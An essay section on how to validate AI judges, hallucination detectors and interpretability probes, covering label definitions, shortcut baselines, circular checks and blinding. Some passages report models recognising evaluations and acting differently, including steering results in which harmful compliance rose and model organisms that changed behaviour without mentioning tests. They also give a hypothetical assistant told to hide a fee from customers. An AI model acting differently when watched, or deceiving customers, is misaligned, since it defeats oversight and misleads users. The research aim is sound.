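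| Answer (reference: "Yes, there is a fee") | Contains an unsupported claim | Contains a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, there is." | no | no |
| "Yes, it is $40." | yes | yes |
| "No." | yes | yes |
| "Yes, it is $25." | yes | no |

The definitions differ only in the last row, where a correct answer includes an additional true statement. Models add such statements very often, and the reference answers in many question sets are only a few words long.

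Neither definition is wrong in itself. A system that has to answer from supplied documents shouldn't add claims from elsewhere, so TRIVIA+ labels unsupported claims as hallucinations. A problem arises when researchers want to know whether answers are false but use labels that record whether they are unsupported. Valjakka and colleagues list several published detectors whose developers labelled answers by comparing them with a short reference. Some of these detectors read model internals.

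To measure the damage, Valjakka and colleagues had three small language models each answer 300 questions from three question sets. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual accuracy, looking things up where the reference did not settle it. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed on 271 (90.3%).

Raw agreement can be misleading because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

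kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each labeller assigned labels at random but kept their overall share of positive labels. Here it was about 50%, and the two labellers exceeded it by about 40 of the possible 50 percentage points, which gives a kappa of 0.808. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

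The researchers then labelled the same answers automatically. They gave judge models one prompt that defined a hallucination as anything the reference does not support (the "support prompt" below) and another that defined it as a contradiction or a false detail (the "accuracy prompt"). They also tried an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, and the word-overlap score ROUGE-L, with its threshold tuned on human labels. By the human labels, 499 of the 900 answers were accurate and 401 were hallucinations. The kappas are the lowest and highest across the three models that wrote the answers:

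| Labeller | Accurate answers marked as hallucinations (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, support prompt | 381 | 4 | 0.02–0.31 |
| GPT-5.4, accuracy prompt | 76 | 47 | 0.62–0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini, support prompt | 255 | 15 | 0.19–0.53 |
| GPT-5-mini, accuracy prompt | 58 | 66 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, support prompt | 84 | 43 | 0.69–0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy prompt | 54 | 58 | 0.71–0.76 |
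| Llama-3-8B, support prompt | 216 | 108 | 0.23–0.37 |
| Llama-3-8B, accuracy prompt | 26 | 260 | 0.22–0.47 |
| Entailment model | 468 | 6 | 0.03–0.05 |
| ROUGE-L | 63 | 195 | 0.35–0.47 |

GPT-5.4's lowest kappa was on the answers written by Mistral-7B. With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 marked 297 of these 300 answers as hallucinations, while the human labeller marked 153. The two agreed on 52% of the answers, but a judge that flags nearly everything would agree with the labeller on about 51% by chance, so the kappa was 0.02.

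GPT-5.4 was arguably following the prompt. The support prompt also prohibited outside knowledge, so the judge had no way to credit a true addition. Claude Opus 4.7 received the same prompt and produced labels much closer to the human ones. The paper doesn't establish why, but Claude may have applied the instruction less literally. If so, GPT-5.4's labels were worse for factual accuracy because it followed the prompt more closely.

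Two further checks support this account. The first suggests that the accuracy prompt's advantage did not come from its greater length or its layout as a series of questions. Giving GPT-5-mini a support prompt with the same structure did not detectably improve its results, and shortening the accuracy prompt did not worsen them. In the second check, removing the additions from a set of answers reduced the share of accurate ones that the support prompt wrongly flagged from 52.9% to 23.2%.

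The accuracy prompt does not solve every problem. It made Llama-3-8B miss 260 of the 401 hallucinations, and even the best judges agreed with the human labeller slightly less than the second person did. Nearly all the comparisons also rest on one person's judgement. That person might have been wrong about some answers, but a few mistakes could not explain a gap of several hundred labels.

More data would not have exposed the problem. With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 labels 86% of the 900 answers as hallucinations, compared with 45% in the human labels. Sampling error is only about ±2 points, and with 90,000 answers it would shrink to about ±0.2 points around the same wrong figure. Correcting for the judge's error rates would help only if the people labelling by hand used the right definition. If they also marked every unsupported claim as a hallucination, GPT-5.4 would appear to make almost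 no errors, and the correction would barely change the 86%.

### Testing a judge in both directions

Researchers often test a judge by changing something that should not matter, such as the formatting of an answer, and checking that the verdict stays the same. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that validity also requires the verdict to change when an edit alters the construct enough to change the correct verdict. The bank's judge of false answers should therefore keep its verdict if an edit turns "There is no fee" into "No fee applies", but change it if the edit produces "There is a fee".

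They measure each condition with one number. Invariance is the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity is the share of meaningful edits that change it.

High invariance doesn't imply high sensitivity. A judge that marks every answer as false never changes its verdict, so its invariance is 1 and its sensitivity is 0. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination of the two scores is possible. Their proof uses a judge that keeps its verdict on any chosen share of the harmless edits and changes it on any chosen share of the meaningful ones, which is possible because no edit belongs to both groups. High sensitivity isn't enough by itself either, because a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has a sensitivity of 1 and an invariance of 0. The paper reports the two scores separately because averaging them would give both of these useless judges 0.5.

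Chen and colleagues asked judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits to the claims widened their scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others strengthened them, for example by deleting "may". Harmless edits changed the formatting, word order or formality.

A language model wrote the edits, and three human annotators judged whether each one changed the meaning. They compared 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. The researchers kept an edit only if most annotators agreed it had the intended effect, which left 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones. The researchers then had seven judge models grade the claims and set each judge's threshold so that its invariance was at least 0.90.

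At those thresholds, the judges had an average invariance of 0.945 and an average sensitivity of 0.319. They kept their verdict after nearly all the harmless edits, but they also kept it after about two thirds of the edits that should have changed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the least, at 0.093. The judges caught wider scope 38.3% of the time, stronger wording 26.2% of the time, and a deleted hedge 21% of the time.

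These judges showed some sensitivity to the construct, since they changed their verdicts about six times as often after meaningful edits as after harmless ones. They were also mostly small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones may well do better. However, the average invariance of 0.945 could be too high, because it doesn't cover harmless edits that add detail. The researchers had planned to include edits that padded a sentence or elaborated on it, but dropped them because the annotators could not agree on whether the added words changed the claim. This omission matters because the support prompt led judges to mark true additions as hallucinations.

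If one of these judges supplied the standard for a probe, the probe would often lose marks for responding correctly to a deleted "may".

### Labels inherited from how an item was made

Labels can also come from the procedure that produced the items, without anyone reading them. Suppose that, to test the lie-detecting probe, the engineer instructs the assistant to hide the fee and labels the resulting 500 answers deceptive. The engineer then instructs it to be candid and labels those 500 answers honest. If the deceptive answers are more cheerful, a probe that detects cheerfulness will score well on this test.

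Chen and colleagues call such labels provenance-inherited, meaning that they depend on how an item was made and not on a reading by someone who doesn't know how it was made. Even if every label is correct and all 500 answers really hide the fee, the set can't show whether a detector responds to deception or to tone.

Chen and colleagues tested how well surface features predict the labels in public datasets that researchers use to check judge models. Most of these datasets pair a better answer with a worse one. Simple predictors trained on features such as length, punctuation and formatting picked the preferred answer in 55% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a result for five datasets, but the range comes from four, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, rates single answers and has no pairs.

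The results for individual sets don't fit the theory neatly. RewardBench requires the better answer to be no longer than the worse one, to stop judges from simply preferring long answers. As a result, picking the shorter answer is correct 59.7% of the time. MT-Bench was the most predictable set, at 67.4%, although its labels come from people's votes and not from how the answers were made. The voters may have partly preferred longer answers, or better answers may actually tend to look different. It isn't possible to tell which from the paper.

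Predictability of 55% to 67% leaves a good judge plenty of room to do better. The same method reached 99.6% on a set whose labels did come entirely from how the items were made, so a high score on that set is almost no evidence that a judge can recognise the construct.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show what happens when researchers train on such labels. One benchmark they examined, Who&When Pro, contains step-by-step records of AI agents at work. Its developers inserted an error at one step of each run, and a judge has to find that step. This should require comparing steps. For example, the judge might notice that the agent says a book is ready to be placed when an earlier step shows it never found the book.

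A simple classifier that looked at the words of one step at a time, and so could not compare steps, found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, which could read the whole run, found it in 58.8% of the 311. The procedure that inserted the faults into those 311 runs had also left the steps after the fault without any written reasoning, so picking the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

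Xu and Gao then fine-tuned two small models on these labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao filled in reasoning for the steps after the error, without changing the error itself, the fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while judges without this training lost at most 9. The fine-tuned models would have looked 41 points better than GPT-4.1 on the original benchmark.

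A method that reads internals can have the same problem. On another benchmark, AFTraj, Xu and Gao tested a probe on the activations of the model Qwen3-8B. The probe located 77.8% of inserted errors but 30.9% of the errors agents made naturally. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The type of task may explain part of the probe's drop, because all the coding errors were inserted and most of the natural errors came from other tasks. Among agentic tasks alone, the probe's gap shrank from 46.9 points to 8.5, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

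### A baseline that cannot see the property

Researchers can test any set of labels with little effort by running a baseline that has no access to the property and measuring how well it predicts the labels. The text-only baseline in *PARALLAX* is one example. If the labels mark errors that only a comparison of steps would reveal, the baseline is given single steps. If they mark false answers, it might be given the length and punctuation of each answer but not the facts. The baseline also needs to be given the items in the same arrangement as the method under test, because labels can be hard to predict when it scores answers one at a time but predictable when it compares them in pairs.

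Chen and colleagues propose reporting the gap between human and baseline agreement with the labels. If people agree with the labels 90% of the time and a length rule agrees 88% of the time, a detector's score of 89% is little evidence that it measures anything beyond length.

*PARALLAX* compares its baseline with 22 methods of detecting hallucinations, most of which use a model's internals. In four of its six datasets, the text given to the model contains the answers to be classified. A baseline that compares only the wording of correct and false answers had an AUROC of 0.98 on one of these, HaluEval, whose false answers were deliberately made up. It scored 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

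DRIFT, a probe that tracks how activations change between a model's layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval, slightly below the text baseline. When the model wrote its own answers to the same questions, its score fell to 0.62. So most of DRIFT's success on the original dataset seems to have come from the way the answers were written.

The other two datasets contain answers that models wrote freely and that people or a judge labelled afterwards. *PARALLAX* reports that the text baseline falls to chance on both, at about 0.50, but its detailed results list a baseline score of 0.77 on HaluBench and none on RAGTruth. DRIFT and an older probe called SAPLMA both scored 0.91 on HaluBench, about 0.14 above even the higher baseline figure. On RAGTruth, they scored 0.47 and 0.46. These results suggest that probes can pick up something beyond wording on some datasets, but a high score on HaluEval is poor evidence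 that they do.

The baseline can also be more complex than a word comparison. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's long mathematical reasoning would end in a wrong answer. They compared the probes with a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked. On two sizes of the model Qwen3, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81, while the text classifier had 0.78 on one and 0.77 on the other. The probe's advantage was statistically clear, but it was smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had required in advance to credit the probe with using the activations.

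Their work also shows that an accurate label can be too coarse for the claim it is used to support. The label "wrong answer" covers problems the model cannot solve, problems it would solve on another attempt, and attempts that one bad step made unrecoverable. The researchers separated these cases by restarting the model from many points in its reasoning and counting how often it still reached the right answer. On the larger model, the probe gave a passing score to 81% of the wrong attempts that a single step had ruined, compared with 47% of those where another attempt could have succeeded. When the task was to find the step that ruined an attempt, no single probe beat a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the reasoning alone. Someone who checked the probe only against final answers might easily have concluded that it could detect where the reasoning went wrong.

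A good score for the baseline doesn't prove that the method under test uses the same cue. In Xu and Gao's experiment, GPT-4.1 had access to the cue that gave away the inserted errors but mostly didn't rely on it. To find out whether a method uses a cue, researchers have to move or remove the cue while leaving the property unchanged and see whether the method's score drops. A good baseline score also doesn't always mean that the labels are bad. Frequent backtracking may be a real sign that a model is struggling, in which case the text baseline is using legitimate evidence of likely errors, and the result shows only that a probe isn't needed to detect them. A poor baseline score rules out only the cues that the baseline could use.

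For the bank's probe, it would be better to remove the cue from the data by using the same sales prompt for accounts with and without a fee. The assistant would then deny the fee in the same cheerful tone whether the denial was true or false, so tone would no longer predict the label. But truth and falsehood are still not the same as honesty and lying, which also depend on what the model believes.

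### Behaviour under test and behaviour in use

A label can correctly describe a model's behaviour in a test and still be wrong about its behaviour with customers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out that safety benchmarks rest on the assumption that test behaviour is representative of behaviour with customers. That assumption is doubtful if a model can recognise a test and act differently because of it.

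Models can often recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from evaluations or real use. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Every judge tended to rate real-use records written by Claude models as more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini models. In an experiment with six models, the identity of the model that wrote the record explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores; ideally, it would explain none. Some apparent skill at recognising tests may therefore be a reaction to another model's style, and Li and colleagues correct for this.

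Recognising a test matters here only if it changes what the model does. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tested this by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it writes. The researchers found a pattern associated with awareness of being tested and steered models towards or away from it. In realistic scenarios, the model Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks 20.1% of the time without steering and 41.8% of the time when steered away from test awareness. An ordinary safety test, which uses no steering, would have shown about half the rate of harmful behaviour found in the steered condition.

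The model QwQ changed in the opposite direction. It carried out 36.2% of the harmful tasks without steering, 28.8% when steered away from test awareness and 56.3% when steered towards it. This is perhaps because a model is more likely to comply when it treats a scenario as an exercise, in which compliance would do less harm. No single correction would work for both models. Steering can also change things other than test awareness, so these figures don't measure the rate of harmful behaviour in real use. They do show that changing something closely tied to test awareness can greatly change the behavioural label.

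In the report it published with Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic declined to give full results for a set of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often stated that it thought it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in the tests to represent what it would do in a real situation.

A test can change a model's behaviour substantially even when the model doesn't mention the test, so checking for mentions isn't enough. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained model organisms to write Python code with more type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) when the context looked like an evaluation. They then resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of being evaluated. The difference in type hints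 between test and ordinary contexts was still 7.0% in one model and 65.3% in another. The behaviour was harmless and deliberately trained, so these numbers don't measure how common the problem is.

Probes don't depend on what the model writes, but they can have the same problem. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that a probe could separate test prompts from real ones in six open models with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, even though at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of awareness. But the real prompts came from a collection of user conversations and the test prompts from an honesty benchmark, so the label again depended on where the item came from, and the probe could have been responding to differences in writing style. Their control with random directions in the activations doesn't rule that out. A text-only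 baseline would help to test for it.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation claims. If the bank's engineer wants to know what produced one particular answer, and the activations and the answer come from the same run, the answer is a fair check even if the model recognised a test. Test answers are weaker evidence for a claim about how the assistant treats customers. Twenty copies of the same bare question, with no customer and no earlier conversation, could easily look like a test, and an assistant that mentions the fee in all twenty might still hide it from a customer. The engineer would also need to compare these answers with logged customer conversations to see how often the assistant denies the fee there.

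## When is checking an explanation circular?

If an explanation and the standard used to check it share a source, the check partly compares the explanation with itself, so even accurate labels for the right property are of little use. This can happen when researchers choose an explanation and score it on the same examples, let the tested method influence the labels, use one explanation method as the standard for another, or treat published explanations as the correct answers.

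### Choosing and scoring on the same examples

Suppose the bank's engineer wants a feature that tracks how strongly the assistant plays down the fee. The engineer has 50 answers, each rated for this, and 10,000 candidate features, and picks the feature that correlates best with the ratings. If all 10,000 features are pure noise, their correlations with the ratings will have a standard deviation of about 0.14 (1/√49). Most will be close to zero, but the highest will be about 0.5. On 50 new answers, the chosen feature will correlate with the ratings at about zero, give or take 0.14.

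An ordinary significance test gives a correlation of 0.5 over 50 examples a p-value of about 0.0002. That is the chance that a single noise feature, picked in advance, correlates at least this strongly. About two in 10,000 noise features should do so, which makes the p-value weaker evidence than it looks when the feature was chosen by searching through that many.

Combining features makes the problem worse. If the engineer averages the 20 best features, reversing the sign of any with a negative correlation, the average will correlate with the ratings at about 0.9. The engineer chose each feature for its accidental match with the same 50 ratings, so averaging preserves those matches while the rest of the noise largely cancels out.

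The remedy is to score the result on held-out examples, set aside before the search begins. If the engineer uses all 50 answers to choose the 20 features and only then sets ten aside, the features' average will still correlate at about 0.9 with those ten, because the engineer used them to choose the features. In cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, the engineer has to repeat the whole selection in every round, starting from all 10,000 features. The same applies to any other choice based on the score, such as which layer of the model to read. In medicine, Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, warn that choosing a test's threshold after seeing the results can make the test look more accurate than it is, especially in small studies.

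In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) called this error double dipping, which means using the same dataset both to select what to analyse and to analyse it. They found spurious effects when they applied widely used analyses to pure noise. A simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows how this happens. It compares brain activity under four conditions, A to D, where A and B have the same true effect. In a region selected for responding more to A than to D, A also appeared to exceed B (p < 0.01), because selecting for high A readings favours spots where noise happened to raise A but not spots where it raised B. The false difference disappeared when independent data defined the region.

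Choosing examples can cause the same problem as choosing features. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study that finds no overall change in how fast a group of neurons fires, and then splits the neurons by their initial rate. Those that started low seem to speed up, partly because an unusually low reading tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The engineer could make this mistake with 100 prompts that all have a true fee-mention rate of 50%. After 30 runs of each, the 20 prompts with the lowest measured rates will average about 37%. If the engineer applies an edit that does nothing and measures those 20 again, they will average about 50%, so the edit will seem to have raised the rate by 13 points. The engineer could catch the mistake by also remeasuring the 20 prompts without the edit, because their average would rise by about the same amount.

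Held-out data does not solve every such problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random, untrained weights. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, at p-values below 0.05. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes these correlations, but a probe on the same activations also achieved better-than-chance accuracy in cross-validation.

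That accuracy was probably real, since even random weights pass on some information about which words a sentence contains, but it isn't evidence that the network had learned anything about sentiment. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and testing whether the trained network does better. For probes, this control eliminated some apparent discoveries and made others much smaller. Rubinov (2023) raises a related problem in brain research in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*. He estimates that more than three thousand studies in a decade may have presented existing knowledge as new discovery because they lacked a suitable benchmark.

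### Labels that depend on the tested method

In medicine, incorporation bias occurs when the test under evaluation forms part of the reference standard. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of a study of X-rays and CT scans for finding faults in shunts, tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the surgeons' decision to operate, but the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding. If a surgeon operated because of a misleading scan, the scan still counted as correct. The researchers had no independent standard and acknowledged that they might have overestimated the sensitivity.

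A related fault, diagnostic review bias, arises when the person who sets the label has seen the test result. A positive result may lead that person to search harder for signs of disease. In the engineer's table of 200 answers, the probe had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%. Suppose a human reviewer now replaces the reruns as the standard. Without the probe's scores, the reviewer's labels would match those from the reruns. But the reviewer sees the scores and adopts the probe's verdict in half the cases where they would otherwise disagree. Eight of the 16 false positives become true positives, and five of the ten false negatives become true negatives. The same probe now has a sensitivity of 88% (38 out of 43) and a specificity of 95% (149 out of 157).

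The remedy is blinding, which means the reviewer labels the answers without seeing the probe's output. If the standard is a judge model, the engineer has to keep the probe's scores out of its prompt, along with anything derived from them, such as highlighting on sentences the probe flagged. Blinding may need to work in the other direction too. Anyone who has to interpret the method's output, for example by deciding what a feature represents, shouldn't know the labels.

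Blinding doesn't help when the probe is one of the tests combined in a composite standard, so the engineer has to leave the probe out of the standard. Discrepancy analysis has a milder form of the same fault, because the probe's disagreements with the judge determine which labels are rechecked, even if the reviewer never sees the probe's output.

A check can also be circular because the label is calculated from the method's own input. Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, found this problem in machine learning for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors define sepsis by a score based on measurements such as bilirubin and urine output. Hagmann and Riezler cite an overview of 22 sepsis prediction studies, all but one of which took their labels from such a definition and used datasets that contained the same measurements. A model trained on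 that data can succeed by learning the definition, and it will then fail on patients whose defining measurements are missing. A probe could mislead the engineer in the same way if the judge marked an answer as playing down the fee whenever the word "fee" was absent, because the probe would only have to detect whether the word was there.

Hagmann and Riezler propose a test for such labels. The test fits a simple model that adds up a separate curve for each input, and searches for the smallest set of inputs that reproduces the labels almost perfectly. If the curves for all other inputs are flat, the labels probably follow a fixed rule based on that small set.

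### One explanation method as the standard for another

Many tests of explanations are also explanation methods. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed this for attribution, which scores each word of an input by its influence on the output. Researchers commonly test such scores by changing the highest-scoring words and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. But deleting one word and measuring the fall is an attribution method called leave-one-out, so a test that deletes words partly measures how closely the method being tested resembles it.

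Ju and colleagues compared leave-one-out with two other methods on a model that classified film reviews. Marg replaces a word with likely alternatives, and HEDGE scores a stretch of text by blanking out the words around it. The table shows their scores on three versions of the test. Higher is better within each row, but scores in different rows are not comparable:

| What the test does | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
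|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces important words | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Blanks out unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method came first on the test that most resembled its own procedure. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to rank attribution methods. That conclusion may be too strong, because the fall in confidence after a deletion is a fact about the model. The first row is a fair comparison for anyone who wants to know what deletion does, but it doesn't show which method best identifies important words in general.

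The dependence is stronger when researchers train one method on another's output. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For both training and testing, they used descriptions from the website Neuronpedia. A language model had written these descriptions based on texts that activated each feature. A judge model scored how closely the trained explainer's descriptions of new features matched Neuronpedia's. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained to explain its own features scored 76.2 out of 100, compared with 58.5 for reusing the description of the most similar training feature.

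Neuronpedia's descriptions score 100 on this scale by definition, so an explainer that corrects one of them scores lower. For example, one feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". Neuronpedia described it as technical terms about computing, while the explainer described it as comparisons and contrasts. A person reviewed 100 of the explainer's descriptions that had scored zero and found that 43.5% of the failures came from poor Neuronpedia labels and 11% from the judge. About 27% were clear mistakes by the explainer, and the other 18% involved features that activate too rarely to describe well.

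Like discrepancy analysis, this review covered only disagreements, so it could not reveal any mistakes that the explainer had learned from the labels.

The value of agreement between two methods depends on how it came about. Suppose 100 features have labels, and 70 of the labels are right. An independent second method that is also right 70% of the time would match the label on the 49 features where both are right, and perhaps on one more where both happen to make the same mistake. A description on which they agree is then right 98% of the time. But suppose the second method is an explainer trained to imitate the labels, and it reproduces 80% of them, right and wrong alike. It matches 56 correct labels and 24 wrong ones, so a description on which they agree is right 70% of the time, no more often than the label alone. This agreement shows that the explainer has learned the labelling procedure,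 but it is no evidence that the procedure works. The explainer may still save a lot of money if the procedure is expensive.

Li and colleagues also used a score that relies less on the labels. Another language model, the simulator, reads a description and predicts where in a text the feature will activate. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. The explainer's descriptions scored 0.45, slightly higher than the 0.43 for the Neuronpedia labels it had learned from. The simulator had also learned from Neuronpedia labels, which may raise the scores of descriptions in their style, but its predictions are still compared with measured activations.

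Li and colleagues used the model's own behaviour as the target in two further experiments. In the first, they added hints such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and trained explainers to predict what the model Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83.4% of the time, a trained Llama 58.1% and an untrained Qwen3-8B 8.9%. In the second, they replaced an activation in Qwen3-8B with one from a different prompt, and the trained copy predicted the outcome exactly 64.0% of the time. A match in these experiments means that a prediction about the model came true, but not necessarily that the explainer read the model's internals, because in the second experiment a version that never received the replacement activation still reached 59.9%.

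Researchers now often use language models both to write and to score explanations of features, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, call a self-referential loop. Their tool compares descriptions from three explainers and scores from three metrics, on the assumption that a description is more reliable if several explainers agree on it. They acknowledge that explainers may agree because they share biases, so the tool also selects features for which experts compare the descriptions with the texts that activate the feature. A classifier trained on the experts' verdicts then sorts the rest of the features, 16,384 in the case study. This leaves the final judgement to people, but a plausible description can mislead them too.

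### Published explanations as the standard

A person's account of how to solve a task is a poor standard for checking explanations of a model that solves it differently. Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, then replaced every question with a blank. The model gave the same answer 64.0% of the time. An explanation that highlighted the question would look sensible to a reader, but it would be wrong about the model for many of these answers.

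Experts who have studied the model's internals should do better. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used such experts' published findings as a standard for an AI agent. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 example prompts and a list of the components in a circuit, and had to work out what each component did. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. In each round, the agent examined the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and designed new experiments. It could look at which words a head drew on, translate a component's output into predicted words, or replace a component's activation with one from another prompt. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components that seemed to do the same job.

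The six tasks came from published circuit analyses of older language models, with 8 to 64 attention heads per circuit. Two, in different models, were versions of indirect object identification. The prompt describes Mary and John going to a store, where John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to continue with "Mary". The other four involved completing acronyms, choosing a year later than a given one, recalling an object's colour, and keeping track of which object is in which box. A judge model, GPT-5, read each of the agent's explanations and matched it to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The agent scored a point if the judge chose the description the experts had given that component.

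The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, though not consistently. A simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one pass, did about as well. Haklay and colleagues point out that a score based on the final explanation doesn't measure how the agent tested its ideas on new prompts. But the similar results could also mean that the extra experiments made little difference.

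Some of the disagreements came from faults in the standard. In the model Pythia-160M, researchers had described head 2.6 as a previous-token head, meaning that it draws on the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of general text. It attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. Even allowing for a sampling error of about 8 points either way, the description fails as a general rule, although it might fit the head better on the prompts that the original study used.

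The box-tracking task had a similar problem. The published analysis described 40 heads as fetching the correct object, and Haklay and colleagues tested all of them on 500 examples. Individual heads attended most strongly to the correct object in 2% to 90% of examples, and only 12 of the 40 did so in more than half. A head can contribute to a task without fetching the correct object every time, but a single description for all 40 obscures large differences between them. An agent that described these heads accurately could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the published analysis.

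The agent might also have known the answers already. Without running any experiments, Claude correctly listed most of the heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit and their roles, and GPT-5 could recall parts of the circuit too. This was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis and rarely used the published terms. For box tracking, Claude said it did not know the published circuit, but still guessed a procedure much like the one in the paper. If a task has only a few plausible solutions, an agent can match the published one by guessing rather than by analysing the model.

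To test how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with randomly shuffled versions of themselves. A system relying only on memory would score just as well with completely shuffled results. Both systems did much worse once the shuffled part made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so memory alone can't explain their scores. Below that level, accuracy barely fell, either because enough of the original pattern remained or because the systems used memory to make up for what was lost. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

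Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no published explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the weights that determine where a head looks and, separately, those that determine what it passes on. After each swap, they measure how far the model's predicted probabilities for the next word have moved, and the average of the two results is the distance between the heads. Good groups should contain heads that are close to each other and far from the rest, which the silhouette score measures:

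silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a head's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. If a is 0.20 and b is 0.25, the score is 0.2. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. These are the average scores for the five tasks that Haklay and colleagues report:

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass system |
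|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects (GPT-2) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect objects (Pythia) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored better than random ones on every task, so the measure seems to pick up something real. On four of the five tasks, groupings with a higher silhouette score tended to agree better with the published groups, but for the Pythia circuit there was practically no relationship. This comparison relies on the standard that the measure was meant to replace, and where the measure and the published groups disagree, it can't show which is wrong.

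Haklay and colleagues describe the measure as a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found. It covers only attention heads, and it tests only how the agent groups them, so a perfect grouping would get the same score even if every description were wrong. Two heads that barely affect the output might also look interchangeable because swapping them changes little. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the measure to choose the best of several runs, which is reasonable, but the winning run's score would then be too high for the same reason as the score of the engineer's best noise feature. That run would need to be scored again on other examples.

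Researchers who compare an agent's explanations with published work can reduce these risks by first prompting the underlying model to see what it can recall of that work, and by using circuits that were unpublished when the model was trained. They can also treat a published description as another hypothesis, as Haklay and colleagues did with head 2.6, and recheck some of the agreements as well as the disagreements.

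### When dependence does no harm

Complete independence is probably too much to ask for. Any explanation of a model and any record of its behaviour come from the same model, and researchers often have only one imperfect method for finding faults in another. In *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher of science Hasok Chang (2004) examines how scientists dealt with this problem when they developed thermometers. To check whether the mercury in a thermometer expands evenly as it warms, they needed to know the true temperature, which required a thermometer they could already trust.

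In the nineteenth century, the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, which is a weaker requirement than being correct. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Chang regards this agreement as a minimum condition for measurement, not final proof, because someone could always vary another detail of the instrument. At some point, scientists had to judge that the agreement was good enough to build on.

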